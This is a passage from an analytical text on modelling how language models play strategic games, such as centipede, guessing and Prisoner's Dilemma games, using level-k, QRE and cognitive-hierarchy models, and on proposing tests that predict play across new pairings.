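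The language-model data provide even less evidence about correlation. Each model answered in a fresh conversation, without a shared signal or any information about its opponent, and some pairs combine answers that the researchers collected separately. Two answers could be related only through features that both prompts shared, such as the order of the actions. If the answers were independent, multiplying the two language models' observed choice frequencies would give an average error of about 0.0025 or less with 200 pairs. Both equilibrium models have errors nearly a hundred times as large, so they mispredict how often each language model chooses each action, and correlation can't be the main problem.

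Zhao and colleagues did not observe games between people and language models. They multiplied the choice frequencies from the human experiment by those of the language models, so the choices in these pairs are independent by construction. To test for correlation, an experimenter would have to give two copies of a model the same irrelevant cue in some games and different cues in others, and see whether their choices match more often when the cue is the same.

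### Predicting new pairings

The simplest way to fix level-k models is to let a player's level depend on the opponent. This describes the label experiments well, but six language models would need a separate level for each of 36 ordered pairings, counting copies, and those levels couldn't be used to predict how a seventh model would play. A version with fewer parameters would give each model one level against people, one against other AIs and one against copies of itself, and keep those levels the same across games.

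That version makes falsifiable predictions. GPT-5 played the equilibrium against AIs "like you" in the guessing game, so it should take at move 1 of a centipede game against a copy of itself. No published study appears to have tested this. The Prisoner's Dilemma results suggest that this version will fail for some models, because no level above 0 cooperates with a copy. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part in both Kim's and Kundu and colleagues' experiments, defected at 100 percent similarity, as predicted, but its 70 percent cooperation at 80 percent similarity does not fit the prediction.

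Heterogeneous QRE is more demanding. It gives each model a single precision parameter, so six numbers should predict all 36 pairings. Its weakness is that it requires beliefs to be correct on average. The twelve models that guessed 0 against other AIs met this requirement only if those AIs were like them. Truncated QRE doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that players underestimate how carefully others choose.

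If players update their beliefs about each other's levels during the game, as in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, no extra parameter is needed for each pairing. Updating can correct a wrong initial belief if the game lasts long enough, but it can't help player 1 at the first move of a centipede game, before the opponent has moved. Language models that misidentify tit-for-tat after seeing its moves may not update well enough to benefit.

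A model's results against one opponent may not predict its results against another. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in a game between a hider and a seeker, against an opponent that models other players' learning. The model's average payoff against that opponent rose from −13.5 to 2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model earned 1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. An analyst who estimated the model's level or precision only from games against the training opponent could not have detected this difference between the roles.

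Overall skill seems to transfer better across opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues found that ratings from tournaments between language models also predicted how well the models did against programmed opponents, whether or not the prompt disclosed the program's strategy. But a rating predicts how well a model will do, while a company preparing for a negotiation needs to know which offers the other side will make and accept.

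A proper test would estimate each repaired model from some pairings and use it to predict the moves in others. Zhao and colleagues tested every pairing of six language models, but the data cannot provide such a test. They fitted each pairing separately, and their prompts did not identify the opponent, so the language models had no basis for playing differently against different opponents.

In a centipede version of this test, the prompt would tell each agent whom it faces. The experimenter would ask the agent how likely its opponent is to take at each move, then compare the answers with what the opponent does. The repaired models would also have to beat a forecast based only on each agent's average rate of taking at each move, regardless of opponent. If they can't, their belief parameters only summarize the pairings that the researcher has already seen.
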